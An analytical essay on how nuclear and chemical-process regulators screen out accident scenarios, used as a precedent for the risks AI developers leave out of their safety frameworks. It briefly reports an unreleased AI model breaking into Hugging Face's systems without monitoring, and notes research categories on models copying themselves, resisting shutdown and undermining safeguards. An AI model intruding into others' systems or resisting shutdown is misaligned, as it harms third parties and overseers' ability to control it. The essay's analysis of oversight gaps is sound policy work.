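# Design-basis and credible-scenario screening in nuclear and process safety as a precedent for excluding AI risks

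## What it means to leave a scenario out of a safety analysis

Designers of nuclear reactors and chemical plants decide in advance which accidents a plant has to withstand. They cannot prepare for everything, so they use a stated test to exclude some scenarios, in a process safety engineers call screening. Companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar choice when they publish policies that name the severe risks they will test for and leave out others.

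The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed most of the reactors now running in the United States without requiring their builders to design for a core meltdown. Chemical engineers who review a plant for hazards usually leave out scenarios in which two unrelated failures happen at once, such as a cooling pump breaking down just as an operator on another line opens the wrong valve. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories when it was first published in December 2023. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

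These omissions are made for different reasons, so an argument that justifies one may not justify the others.

### Scenario, frequency, consequence and risk

Much of that vocabulary goes back to two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? A scenario, *s*, is one thing that can go wrong. Its likelihood is *p* and its consequence, the damage it does, is *x*. The risk is then the whole list of such triplets:

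R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In practice, each scenario is a category. "Pipe break" stands for breaks of many sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The damage can also have several dimensions, such as deaths and lost property.

Risk is often expressed as probability times consequence, which gives a single expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also includes this formula. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years both have an expected toll of one death a year, yet few people would regulate them alike. Screening usually concerns rare, severe accidents, for which it matters most to keep probability and consequence separate.

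The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (1992) recommends using "risk" to mean only the likelihood of a specified undesired event, so that nobody can call the same plant high-risk in one sense and low-risk in another. It calls the potential to do harm a "hazard." A "low risk" in a chemical plant's documents may therefore refer to an event that is unlikely but catastrophic.

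Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the number of times an event would occur over a very long run of operation, which an observer could in principle measure. A probability expresses a state of knowledge. An analyst who has never seen the event is uncertain about its frequency, and can express that uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible frequencies. For example, an analyst's best estimate might be one occurrence in a million years, with a one-in-ten chance that the true frequency is higher than once in a hundred thousand years. If the cut-off frequency (the yearly frequency below which a scenario may be dropped) lies between those two figures, the scenario is dropped when the test uses the best estimate and kept when it uses the pessimistic end of the distribution.

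A safety analysis also leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the first large study of American reactor accidents, published in 1975, objected that a finite list cannot cover infinitely many ways to fail. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added an "other" category to the list for these scenarios. They proposed estimating its frequency as they would for any scenario, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence in this case is that nothing in the category has happened yet.

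If an event has a constant yearly frequency *f*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years of operation is e^(−fT). For example, if the frequency were three in ten thousand per year, the chance of seeing no events in 10,000 plant-years would be only about 5%, so a record that long without an event is strong evidence against that frequency. The chance would be about 99% at a frequency of one in a million and even higher at one in a billion, so the record is almost no help in distinguishing those two. Designers of hazardous plants often want assurance in this range.

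Kaplan and Garrick note that if an unlisted scenario had occurred, analysts would have moved it onto the list. The "other" row for unlisted scenarios therefore always shows zero occurrences, even just after an accident that nobody had listed. The number of times analysts have had to add a row after an accident seems a better guide to what is still missing.

### From the list to the plant

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how likely failure scenarios are in complicated systems. They draw event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which work backward from an outcome to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Then they combine the failure probabilities of the parts. The result covers both the probability and the consequences of the failure scenarios, which is how the risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes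 quantitative analysis in general.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all alternating-current power (a station blackout) once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year). If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single cause, such as a flooded basement or a contaminated fuel tank, disables both generators when the plant needs them, blackouts from that cause alone occur once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.001 per year).

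The flooded basement is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that the analyst had counted as independent. With a cut-off of once in 50,000 years, the analyst would exclude the blackout only by assuming that the safeguards fail independently. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives power failure, lightning and earthquake as examples of common causes. An earthquake is an especially difficult case because it can cut the grid supply and damage the generators together, so the analyst can't multiply the three numbers as if they were independent.

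As well as doing the arithmetic, engineers use defence in depth, which means building several different and independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. Independence matters more than the number of layers. Two identical generators provide redundancy, but a diesel generator and a battery also provide diversity, so one fault is less likely to disable both. These layers can also help in accidents that nobody listed, because a strong containment building holds back radioactive material whatever released it, up to the limits of the building's strength.

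The design basis is the set of events and conditions that a plant must be shown to withstand to get its licence. The NRC glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the term as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems needed to protect public health and safety. The design basis is a list for designers to work to, so it can leave out an accident that is known to be physically possible.

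"Credible" is a looser term than "design-basis". A credible scenario is one that the people in charge judge likely enough to need analysis or protection, and each field sets its own test. Nuclear regulators sometimes tie the judgement to a yearly frequency, while process engineers often use rules of thumb, such as the one about unrelated failures. Numerical criteria still require judgement. The Institution of Chemical Engineers warned that risk assessments are generally accurate only to an order of magnitude, so nobody can apply such criteria rigidly.

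### What an AI safety framework is

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. OpenAI's is typical. It uses the term "Tracked Category" for an area of capability that meets five criteria and therefore requires testing and safeguards. For each category, OpenAI keeps a threat model that describes how the capability could lead to a particular severe harm. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

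No regulator licenses a model against these thresholds the way the NRC licenses a reactor against its design basis. The developer writes the list and can change it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was doing so. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had only imagined before.

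OpenAI wrote a separate policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, among the risks it addresses, whereas another of the company's policies omits persuasion. But OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it, though it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

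### Four ways to be excluded

People who say that a safety analysis "excluded" a scenario may mean any of four things.

The scenario may be *unforeseen*, meaning that nobody thought of it and so nobody decided to exclude it. A better cut-off would not have prevented the omission. One remedy is a wider search, such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a plant's diagrams line by line and asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour. OpenAI's 2023 framework attempted such a search by including a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". Another remedy is protection that does not depend on knowing the accident in advance.

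Analysts may also consider a scenario and leave it out as *too unlikely*. Regulators have treated meltdowns this way. According to the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents*, the phrase covers sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they were judged too improbable. The rule about two unrelated failures also excludes scenarios as unlikely, but it is a general presumption, so engineers don't have to calculate the probability of each pair. Excluding a scenario as too unlikely fails when the estimate is wrong, and a hidden common cause is an obvious way for that to happen.

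AI developers rarely state a yearly frequency, but they make similar judgements about what a model can do. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated the model.

A scenario can also be *out of scope*, regardless of its likelihood, because its harm falls below the severity that a rule addresses or because the rule covers something else. British regulations on hazardous installations, as the Institution of Chemical Engineers described them in 1992, applied to listed substances and used prescribed quantities to identify the sites of concern. Quantity is a stand-in for danger, chosen because an inspector can check it, so a site below the prescribed amount could still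 have an accident, and a site above it might threaten nobody if no one lived within range.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in this way. It wrote that the framework covers risks meeting a specific definition of severe harm, that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It did not claim that AI-driven manipulation was improbable. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe similarly suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

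The choice of severity threshold greatly affects which harms are counted. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's Frontier Governance Framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed two hundred people would meet the second threshold but not the first.

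Finally, a scenario may be *analysed only*, meaning that someone studies it but no rule requires anyone to protect against it. The NRC states that analysts examine sequences beyond the design basis to understand what a design can withstand. A meltdown can therefore be too unlikely for the design basis and still be analysed. OpenAI's Research Categories come close to this. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it. The company commits to developing threat models and measurements for these areas and attaches some duties to them, but not the thresholds that come with a Tracked Category.

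Nuclear regulators' practice of excluding very improbable accidents cannot, on its own, justify excluding persuasion as an AI risk, since nobody excluded it for being improbable. If there is a precedent for that decision, it lies in rules about scope, and one would have to ask whether another body covers what those rules leave out.

### Whether the precedent carries over

Do nuclear and process safety justify AI developers in excluding risks, and under what conditions? Developers have invited the comparison. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets the goal of making safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper borrows the idea from other safety-critical industries, and acknowledges that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation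 or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

One view is that developers should exclude risks by stated criteria, because testing and expert attention are limited and published criteria let outsiders see what a company has left out and argue about it. OpenAI defended the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework in roughly these terms, promising a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). This approach depends heavily on whether anyone can reliably apply the criteria to harms with little or no record.

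Others hold that nobody should exclude a risk as "not credible", because people judge credibility worst where they need that judgement most, with new technology and rare events. Kaplan and Garrick answered the general worry about missing scenarios by arguing that every course of action has them, including the decision not to build, so the worry cannot settle the choice by itself. That is a good answer to someone who wants to ban reactors on this ground alone, but a weaker one to someone who only asks that a low estimate not end the inquiry.

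A third position keeps lighter duties for scenarios outside the main list. A nuclear version of this is design extension conditions, the international term for selected events beyond the design basis that operators must still analyse under less strict rules. People disagree about how light the duties can become. Requiring operators to study a meltdown costs far less than requiring the plant to survive one, but if nobody has to act on the study, it does not make the plant safer.

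## How nuclear regulators decide which accidents a plant must withstand

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, at first relied on distance to protect the public. In 1950 its safety advisers proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 10,000-kilowatt research reactor needed a radius of one mile, while a modern power reactor that produces 3 million kilowatts of heat would need about 17 miles, or more than 900 square miles of land. Utilities wanted plants near their customers, so designers enclosed reactors in containment buildings, and the AEC had to decide what a containment should be able to hold.

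### The maximum credible accident

By the late 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged plants against a single case, the "maximum credible accident". An applicant for a licence described the worst accident that engineers considered credible at the plant, then calculated the radiation dose to somebody standing at the edge of the site. For water-cooled reactors, the standard case became a break in the largest cooling pipe, after which the fuel overheats and melts and radioactive material escapes into a containment building that stays intact. The AEC kept the idea in its 1962 siting regulations, which required applicants to assume a release at least as hazardous as that from any credible accident. The dose at the boundary could not exceed 25 rem in two hours, five times a nuclear worker's current annual limit.

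The word "credible" had no numerical definition. A sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor core would have been worse than a broken pipe, and engineers could not promise that a containment would survive it. They left it out of the accidents a plant had to withstand because they judged it incredible, given how thick and carefully made the vessels were.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged applications case by case because reactor designs varied and nobody had much operating experience. In 1956 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's panel of outside experts, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC also had a legal duty to promote nuclear power. One commissioner, Willard Libby,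 worried in 1955 that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and the AEC later let a group of utilities start building an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite the panel's reservations. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history of the AEC's early regulation, returns often to the wish to protect the public without holding back the industry.

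### WASH-740 and the first probabilities

The Price-Anderson Act, an insurance bill under which the government would share liability for reactor accidents, brought probabilities into the debate. While Congress was preparing the bill, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, answered in 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. Its analysts considered a sudden loss of cooling water in which both the emergency cooling system and the containment also failed. They estimated that this could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the NRC historian Thomas Wellock in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

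The AEC had no data to calculate how likely the worst-case accident was, so it polled experts. They put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC called this "exceedingly low" but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year and capped liability at $560 million, about 8% of the estimated worst-case damage. The government thus made some financial provision for an accident that the AEC did not require any plant to withstand.

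Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The new consequence figures were worse because reactors had grown. The AEC hoped that a probability would put these figures in context and hired the Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. The firm could conclude from the short operating record only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that upper limit, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A separate estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and system diagrams, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

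The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 200,000. The record was so short that it could set only an upper limit. To get a lower estimate, the analysts had to multiply the failure probabilities of individual parts, and they had no way to check the result.

### The molten core

In 1966, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reviewing two large plants, Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts recognised that a molten core in a reactor of that size might melt through its vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after engineers' joke that the core would keep going all the way to China.

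The finding undermined the maximum credible accident analysis, which had assumed that the containment would hold even if the core melted. A melting core might itself break the containment, so the two barriers were not independent.

Some ACRS members wanted stronger containments and safety systems that differed from one another. General Electric (GE), which built the Dresden reactor, wanted to make the emergency cooling system so redundant that the core would never melt, and to design the containment on that assumption. GE executive Robert Richards mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. GE also argued that the AEC's list of design accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, as later happened at Three Mile Island. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, replied that the company failed to see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature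 and in objective".

GE proposed that the AEC relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling, and the AEC refused. But a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory endorsed the industry's main claim, that a sufficiently redundant and reliable cooling system would make a meltdown not credible. The AEC changed its draft design rules accordingly. The 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". An industry association went further and argued that research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

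Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, saw that until then the AEC could argue that even the worst accident would release nothing, because the containment would hold. Afterwards it had to admit that a disaster was possible and argue that it was very unlikely. In his words, reactor safety became "probabilistic", but the AEC had adopted no numerical criterion for how unlikely a disaster had to be.

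That confidence in the cooling systems was not yet justified. The AEC moved research money from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, which made sense if a meltdown was not credible but left the agency knowing less about meltdowns if that judgement was wrong. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The AEC did not open hearings on how well the cooling systems had to perform until January 1972, about five years after it had accepted that they would prevent a meltdown.

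### Transients without shutdown

The industry's solution also assumed that the reactor would shut down when it needed to. Plants regularly suffer disturbances, called transients, such as an interruption in the water supply to the steam system. The reactor then scrams, meaning that control rods drop or are driven into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, asked what would happen if the rods did not go in. He argued that the industry, by declining to prepare for a molten core, had placed "the entire burden of protecting the public on the reactor shutdown system".

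He estimated that a typical plant had a transient about once a year and that scrams failed about once in a thousand attempts, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year. His estimate included common-cause failures, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany.

The companies that sold reactors disagreed, and Wellock gives the estimates that followed:

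| Source | Estimated chance of a failed shutdown |
|---|---|
| Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Epler | About 1 in 1,000 |
| AEC staff | 1 in 1,000 |
| General Electric | Less than 1 in 400 trillion |

All four American reactor vendors argued that the event was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

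GE's figure is about 400 billion times smaller than the staff's. Analysts can reach numbers that small by multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. If five relays each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that all five fail together is one in a thousand trillion, provided that nothing can disable them all at once. If a shared defect has even a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, the true figure is about 100 billion times higher. Shared defects had already occurred in the German relays.

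The dispute lasted 15 years and forced the AEC's staff to write down a numerical goal for the first time. Under this informal goal, the probability of a major accident of any kind should be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and the probability of any individual scenario, such as a failed shutdown, a pipe break or tornado damage, should be below one in ten million.

The staff had no way to verify such a goal. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in ten million reactor-years would take about 30 million reactor-years without one, or 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The division by ten also assumes that few scenarios are near the limit. Ten scenarios at one in ten million add up to the overall goal, but a hundred exceed it tenfold even though each meets its own limit. Any method that screens scenarios one at a time has this problem, because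 the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the list.

In 1984 the NRC issued a rule requiring specific equipment to deal with failed shutdowns, but it kept such failures outside the design basis.

### Class 9 accidents

A 1970 law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions, including reactor licences. For these assessments, the AEC sorted accidents into nine classes by severity. Class 8 covered design-basis accidents, and Class 9 covered everything worse. The AEC left Class 9 out of its environmental reviews because it put the probability of such an accident at one in 100 million, which it considered not credible.

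The Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support that claim with more than judgement. In 1971 a federal court hearing a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland ruled that the AEC had to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. Meanwhile, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska was asking for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC had promised him a new study instead.

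That promise led to the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Most of those meltdowns would have released little radioactivity, so the figure is not directly comparable with the AEC's one in 100 million. But the team put even the worst releases at around one in a million, a hundred times more likely than the AEC had assumed when it excluded the whole class.

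Reviewers criticised the study's data, calculations and comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly disowned it in 1979. Its numbers were uncertain, but they came from an analysis that outsiders could examine, whereas the Class 9 figure was a judgement that the AEC could not support when asked. The NRC dropped the exclusion in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island.

### The criteria in use

The NRC's regulations still contain no general test for which events belong in the design basis. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC acknowledges that its main list of definitions uses the term "design basis events" without defining it or giving criteria for choosing such events. Applicants have traditionally worked from a chapter of the NRC's manual for reviewers, which lists the transients and accidents to analyse for large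 water-cooled reactors.

The main criterion for natural hazards is General Design Criterion 2, which grew out of drafts written in the 1960s. It requires important equipment to withstand the most severe earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and similar events reported for the site and its surroundings, with enough margin to allow for the limits of the record. A 100-year record has only about a 1% chance of containing a flood that comes once in 10,000 years on average, so protection against such a flood depends almost entirely on the margin.

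The single-failure rule requires designers to show that, once an accident has begun, the safety systems can do their job even if any one component fails. The AEC's 1965 draft applied the rule to the systems that shut a reactor down, and the 1967 draft extended it to electric power and cooling. The hypothetical plant with two emergency generators passes because if one fails when the grid goes down, the other still runs. The rule doesn't cover both failing together unless a single event caused it, because the NRC counts several failures from one occurrence as one failure. A basement flood that disabled both generators would therefore count as one failure, but the analysis would include it only if someone had thought of flooding.

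The rule does not use probabilities. A designer must assume a single failure even if it is very unlikely, but may ignore two independent failures even if each is fairly common. This makes the rule easy to apply and check, and also explains how a station blackout could remain outside the design basis.

Where regulators do use frequencies, they do not use them in the same way:

| Test | Yearly frequency | What the frequency counts |
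|---|---|---|
| NRC review of nearby hazards | About 1 in 10 million | Radioactive releases above the dose limits |
| NRC design tornado | 1 in 10 million | Winds stronger than the design speed |
| NEI 18-04, lower limit for design-basis events | 1 in 10,000 | A whole accident sequence |
| NEI 18-04, lower limit for events beyond the design basis | 1 in 2 million | A whole accident sequence |
| UK design-basis analysis, plant faults | 1 in 100,000 | The initial fault |
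| UK design-basis analysis, natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Events more severe than the design value |
| Yucca Mountain repository | 1 in 100 million | An event or process affecting the site |

The British frequency limit for plant faults is a hundred times higher than the American one for nearby hazards, but the difference in strictness is smaller. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts how often something first goes wrong, before any safety system responds. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 years and the safety system fails once in a thousand times, a release occurs once in 100 million years, which would pass the American test.

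ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, applies design-basis analysis to every fault that is more frequent than a set limit and would have serious radiological consequences if nothing stopped it. The analysis assumes the worst single failure among the safety measures and does not rely on ordinary equipment that might happen to help. ONR limits the range of faults so that the demands on construction and operation do not become "unduly onerous". Rarer faults still go through probabilistic and severe-accident analysis, under less strict requirements. Plant owners must also review their safety cases periodically, so a fault that fell below the limit when the plant opened can rise above it later.

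NEI 18-04 is a method for newer reactor types, written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC in 2020. It sorts accident sequences into three bands. Sequences expected more often than once in 100 years are anticipated occurrences, those between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years are design-basis events, and those between once in 10,000 and once in 2 million years are beyond the design basis. The permitted dose is higher for less frequent sequences. Sequences rarer than once in 2 million years fall outside the bands, but analysts keep them in the risk assessment to check for sudden jumps in consequences.

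The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a similar scheme in 1967 because he found the choice of design-basis accidents arbitrary. He plotted the probability of each accident against the radioactive iodine it would release and drew a limit line across the graph. He bent the line to demand extra protection against the largest accidents because he believed the public minded one big accident more than many small ones.

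In the hypothetical plant, a station blackout is beyond the design basis if the two generators fail independently, but the shared cause raises its frequency to just above once in 10,000 years, which makes it a design-basis event. NEI 18-04 addresses some of the uncertainty in such estimates by having analysts consider the range around each one as well as its average. If the range crosses a boundary between bands, they evaluate the sequence in both. This helps when the range is realistic, but not when the model omits the shared cause.

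The United States planned to store nuclear waste permanently at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but never built the repository. The NRC's rules let the project's analysts ignore any event with less than a one-in-100-million chance of occurring per year, which is far stricter than the reactor tests because the waste stays dangerous for so long. Over 10,000 years the cut-off is equivalent to a one-in-10,000 chance, and over a million years to about 1%. Estimates from a panel of earth scientists led the Department of Energy to put the chance of molten rock entering the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million per year. This average was just above the cut-off, so the department had to analyse the scenario, although part of the panel's range was below the cut-off.

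### Screening an aircraft crash by hand

Reactors near flight paths face the risk that an airliner will fall on them, and the NRC's manual for reviewers has a formula for it:

P = C × N × A / w

*P* is the expected number of crashes into the plant per year. *C* is the crash rate per mile flown, *N* is the number of flights per year along the airway, *A* is the plant's effective target area in square miles and *w* is the width of the airway in miles. Multiplying *C* by *N* gives the number of crashes per year for each mile of the airway's length. Dividing by *w* gives crashes per year per square mile, assuming they are spread evenly across the airway's width, and multiplying by *A* gives *P*.

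The manual uses a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile for commercial aircraft. Suppose a 10-mile-wide airway passes over the plant, and the plant has a target area of 0.05 square miles, or 32 acres. The target area is larger than the buildings because an aircraft can skid into them or clip them on the way down.

With 20,000 flights a year, about 55 a day, the result is:

P = (4 × 10⁻¹⁰) × 20,000 × 0.05 / 10 = 4 × 10⁻⁸

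This is one crash in 25 million years, below the cut-off of about one in ten million per year, so the applicant may leave aircraft crashes out of the design basis. With 150,000 flights a year, about 410 a day, the result is:

P = (4 × 10⁻¹⁰) × 150,000 × 0.05 / 10 = 3 × 10⁻⁷

This is one crash in about 3.3 million years, which fails the test. For this plant the cut-off falls at 50,000 flights a year.

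A plant whose estimate is above the cut-off can still pass. The formula counts every crash, but the cut-off applies only to crashes that release radioactivity above the dose limits. If only one crash in ten would cause such a release, the estimate for the busy airway falls to 3 in 100 million and the plant passes. The NRC's reviewers may also accept an estimate of around one in a million if the applicant gives good reasons to think the true figure is lower. Otherwise the designer has to strengthen the plant against a crash.

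The inputs deserve as much attention as the cut-off. Air traffic may grow over a plant's decades of operation, and 20,000 flights a year growing by 4% annually would exceed 50,000 after 24 years. Analysts also have to add up all the sources of risk, because two airways that each contribute a risk of 6 in 100 million are below the cut-off individually but exceed it when combined.

The formula uses the rate of accidental crashes, so it does not cover deliberate ones. The NRC handles attacks separately, through the "design-basis threat". In 2009, eight years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, but it did not make the impact part of the design basis. That requirement may end, because the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a schedule of planned rules from March 2026, included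 a "sunset rule" on aircraft impact assessment.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

Since 29 April 2026, applicants have been able to choose among three sets of NRC licensing rules. The two older ones, Parts 50 and 52, rely mainly on the established list of accidents. The new one, Part 53, covers any type of reactor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as optional and less prescriptive. Another law firm's guide, Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, notes that applicants must in return build robust risk models and show that their designs meet performance criteria. An applicant under Part 53 therefore relies more on its own estimates of what can go wrong and how often.

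President Trump ordered a broader revision on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and, where feasible, adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". Power Magazine reported that the NRC chairman, Ho Nieh, called the result "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years".

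The NRC's main response on accident selection is its July 2026 proposal, which would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in the agency's general definitions for the first time. The numerical thresholds would go into a separate guidance document, and applicants could use another approach if they justified it. The thresholds would also be easier to tighten or loosen in guidance than in a regulation.

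The NRC chose to sort events by how often the initial fault occurs, as the British do, rather than by the frequency of the whole sequence, as in NEI 18-04. Its reason was cost, since estimating sequence frequencies usually requires a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not demand. Loss of grid power is common, so it would stay on the list whatever followed it. A very rare initial fault could drop off the list even if the plant had almost no defence against it, because this method leaves out how likely the safety systems are to fail afterwards.

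The NRC acknowledges that the new definitions could exclude some events as "non-credible". The treatment of failed shutdowns and station blackouts would not change, because separate regulations cover them. Applicants would also no longer have to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and could propose a different accident to test how the reactor controls its nuclear reaction. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the NRC expected the full set of changes to save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion, and quoted Nieh as saying it removes "unnecessary conservatism".

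Much of that conservatism compensates for weak data. When the AEC's staff set a goal of one in ten million per scenario, they had no way to check whether a plant met it, and even with more operating experience, regulators still cannot do so for the rarest events. The order's phrase "where feasible" allows for this limit. Data can support thresholds for common faults such as a lost water supply, but the NRC will still have to rely on models and judgement for the rarest ones.

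The ACRS, whose reviews exposed the China syndrome and whose consultant raised the problem of failed shutdowns, will have a narrower role. The White House (2025) ordered the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law requires and limit its reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC announced a rule doing so on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The reactors at Dresden and Indian Point might have been hard to classify under that test, since they were larger versions of a familiar technology and the danger came from their size.

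The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules. By early September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described the NRC as "nearly done" with proposing them. Later that month, the agency proposed a second broad set of changes to reactor licensing and oversight (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order only in late October (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). That rule lets applicants reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. The July proposal does not appear to have become final by early December, so its new definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events were not yet in force.

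## How process safety decides which scenarios are credible

Chemical plants differ too much for one list of accidents to serve them all, so the company that runs a plant usually writes its own. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a process hazard analysis (PHA), a study by a team of engineers and operators that the company must update every five years. OSHA gives little advice on which scenarios to include. Paraliticci's *Developing Credible Scenarios for a PHA* reports that the agency's guidance explains the purpose of the analysis and refers readers to 18 other sources. The team itself decides whether a cause is credible.

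### Where scenarios drop out

Many teams use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a line-by-line search for departures from a plant's intended behaviour, called deviations. In a pipe that feeds a tank, deviations include no flow, too much flow, reverse flow and high pressure. For each one, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences and lists the existing safeguards.

A complete scenario consists of a cause, an event and a consequence. The *CHEF Manual* (2020), a training text from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives an example. A level controller fails (the cause), a tank of the toxic liquid acrylonitrile overflows (the event), and vapour enters a nearby building, where it could kill up to three people (the consequence).

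Teams drop scenarios for several reasons. Some are physically impossible, such as an internal explosion in a tank of liquid that can't burn. Some have a cause that nobody on the team finds plausible, and others require two unrelated failures at the same time. The team then estimates the risk of the remaining scenarios and may use the company's screening criteria to exclude the low-risk ones from more detailed study. Only this last step uses an estimate, so when a team drops a scenario as implausible, a later reviewer has no frequency figure to correct.

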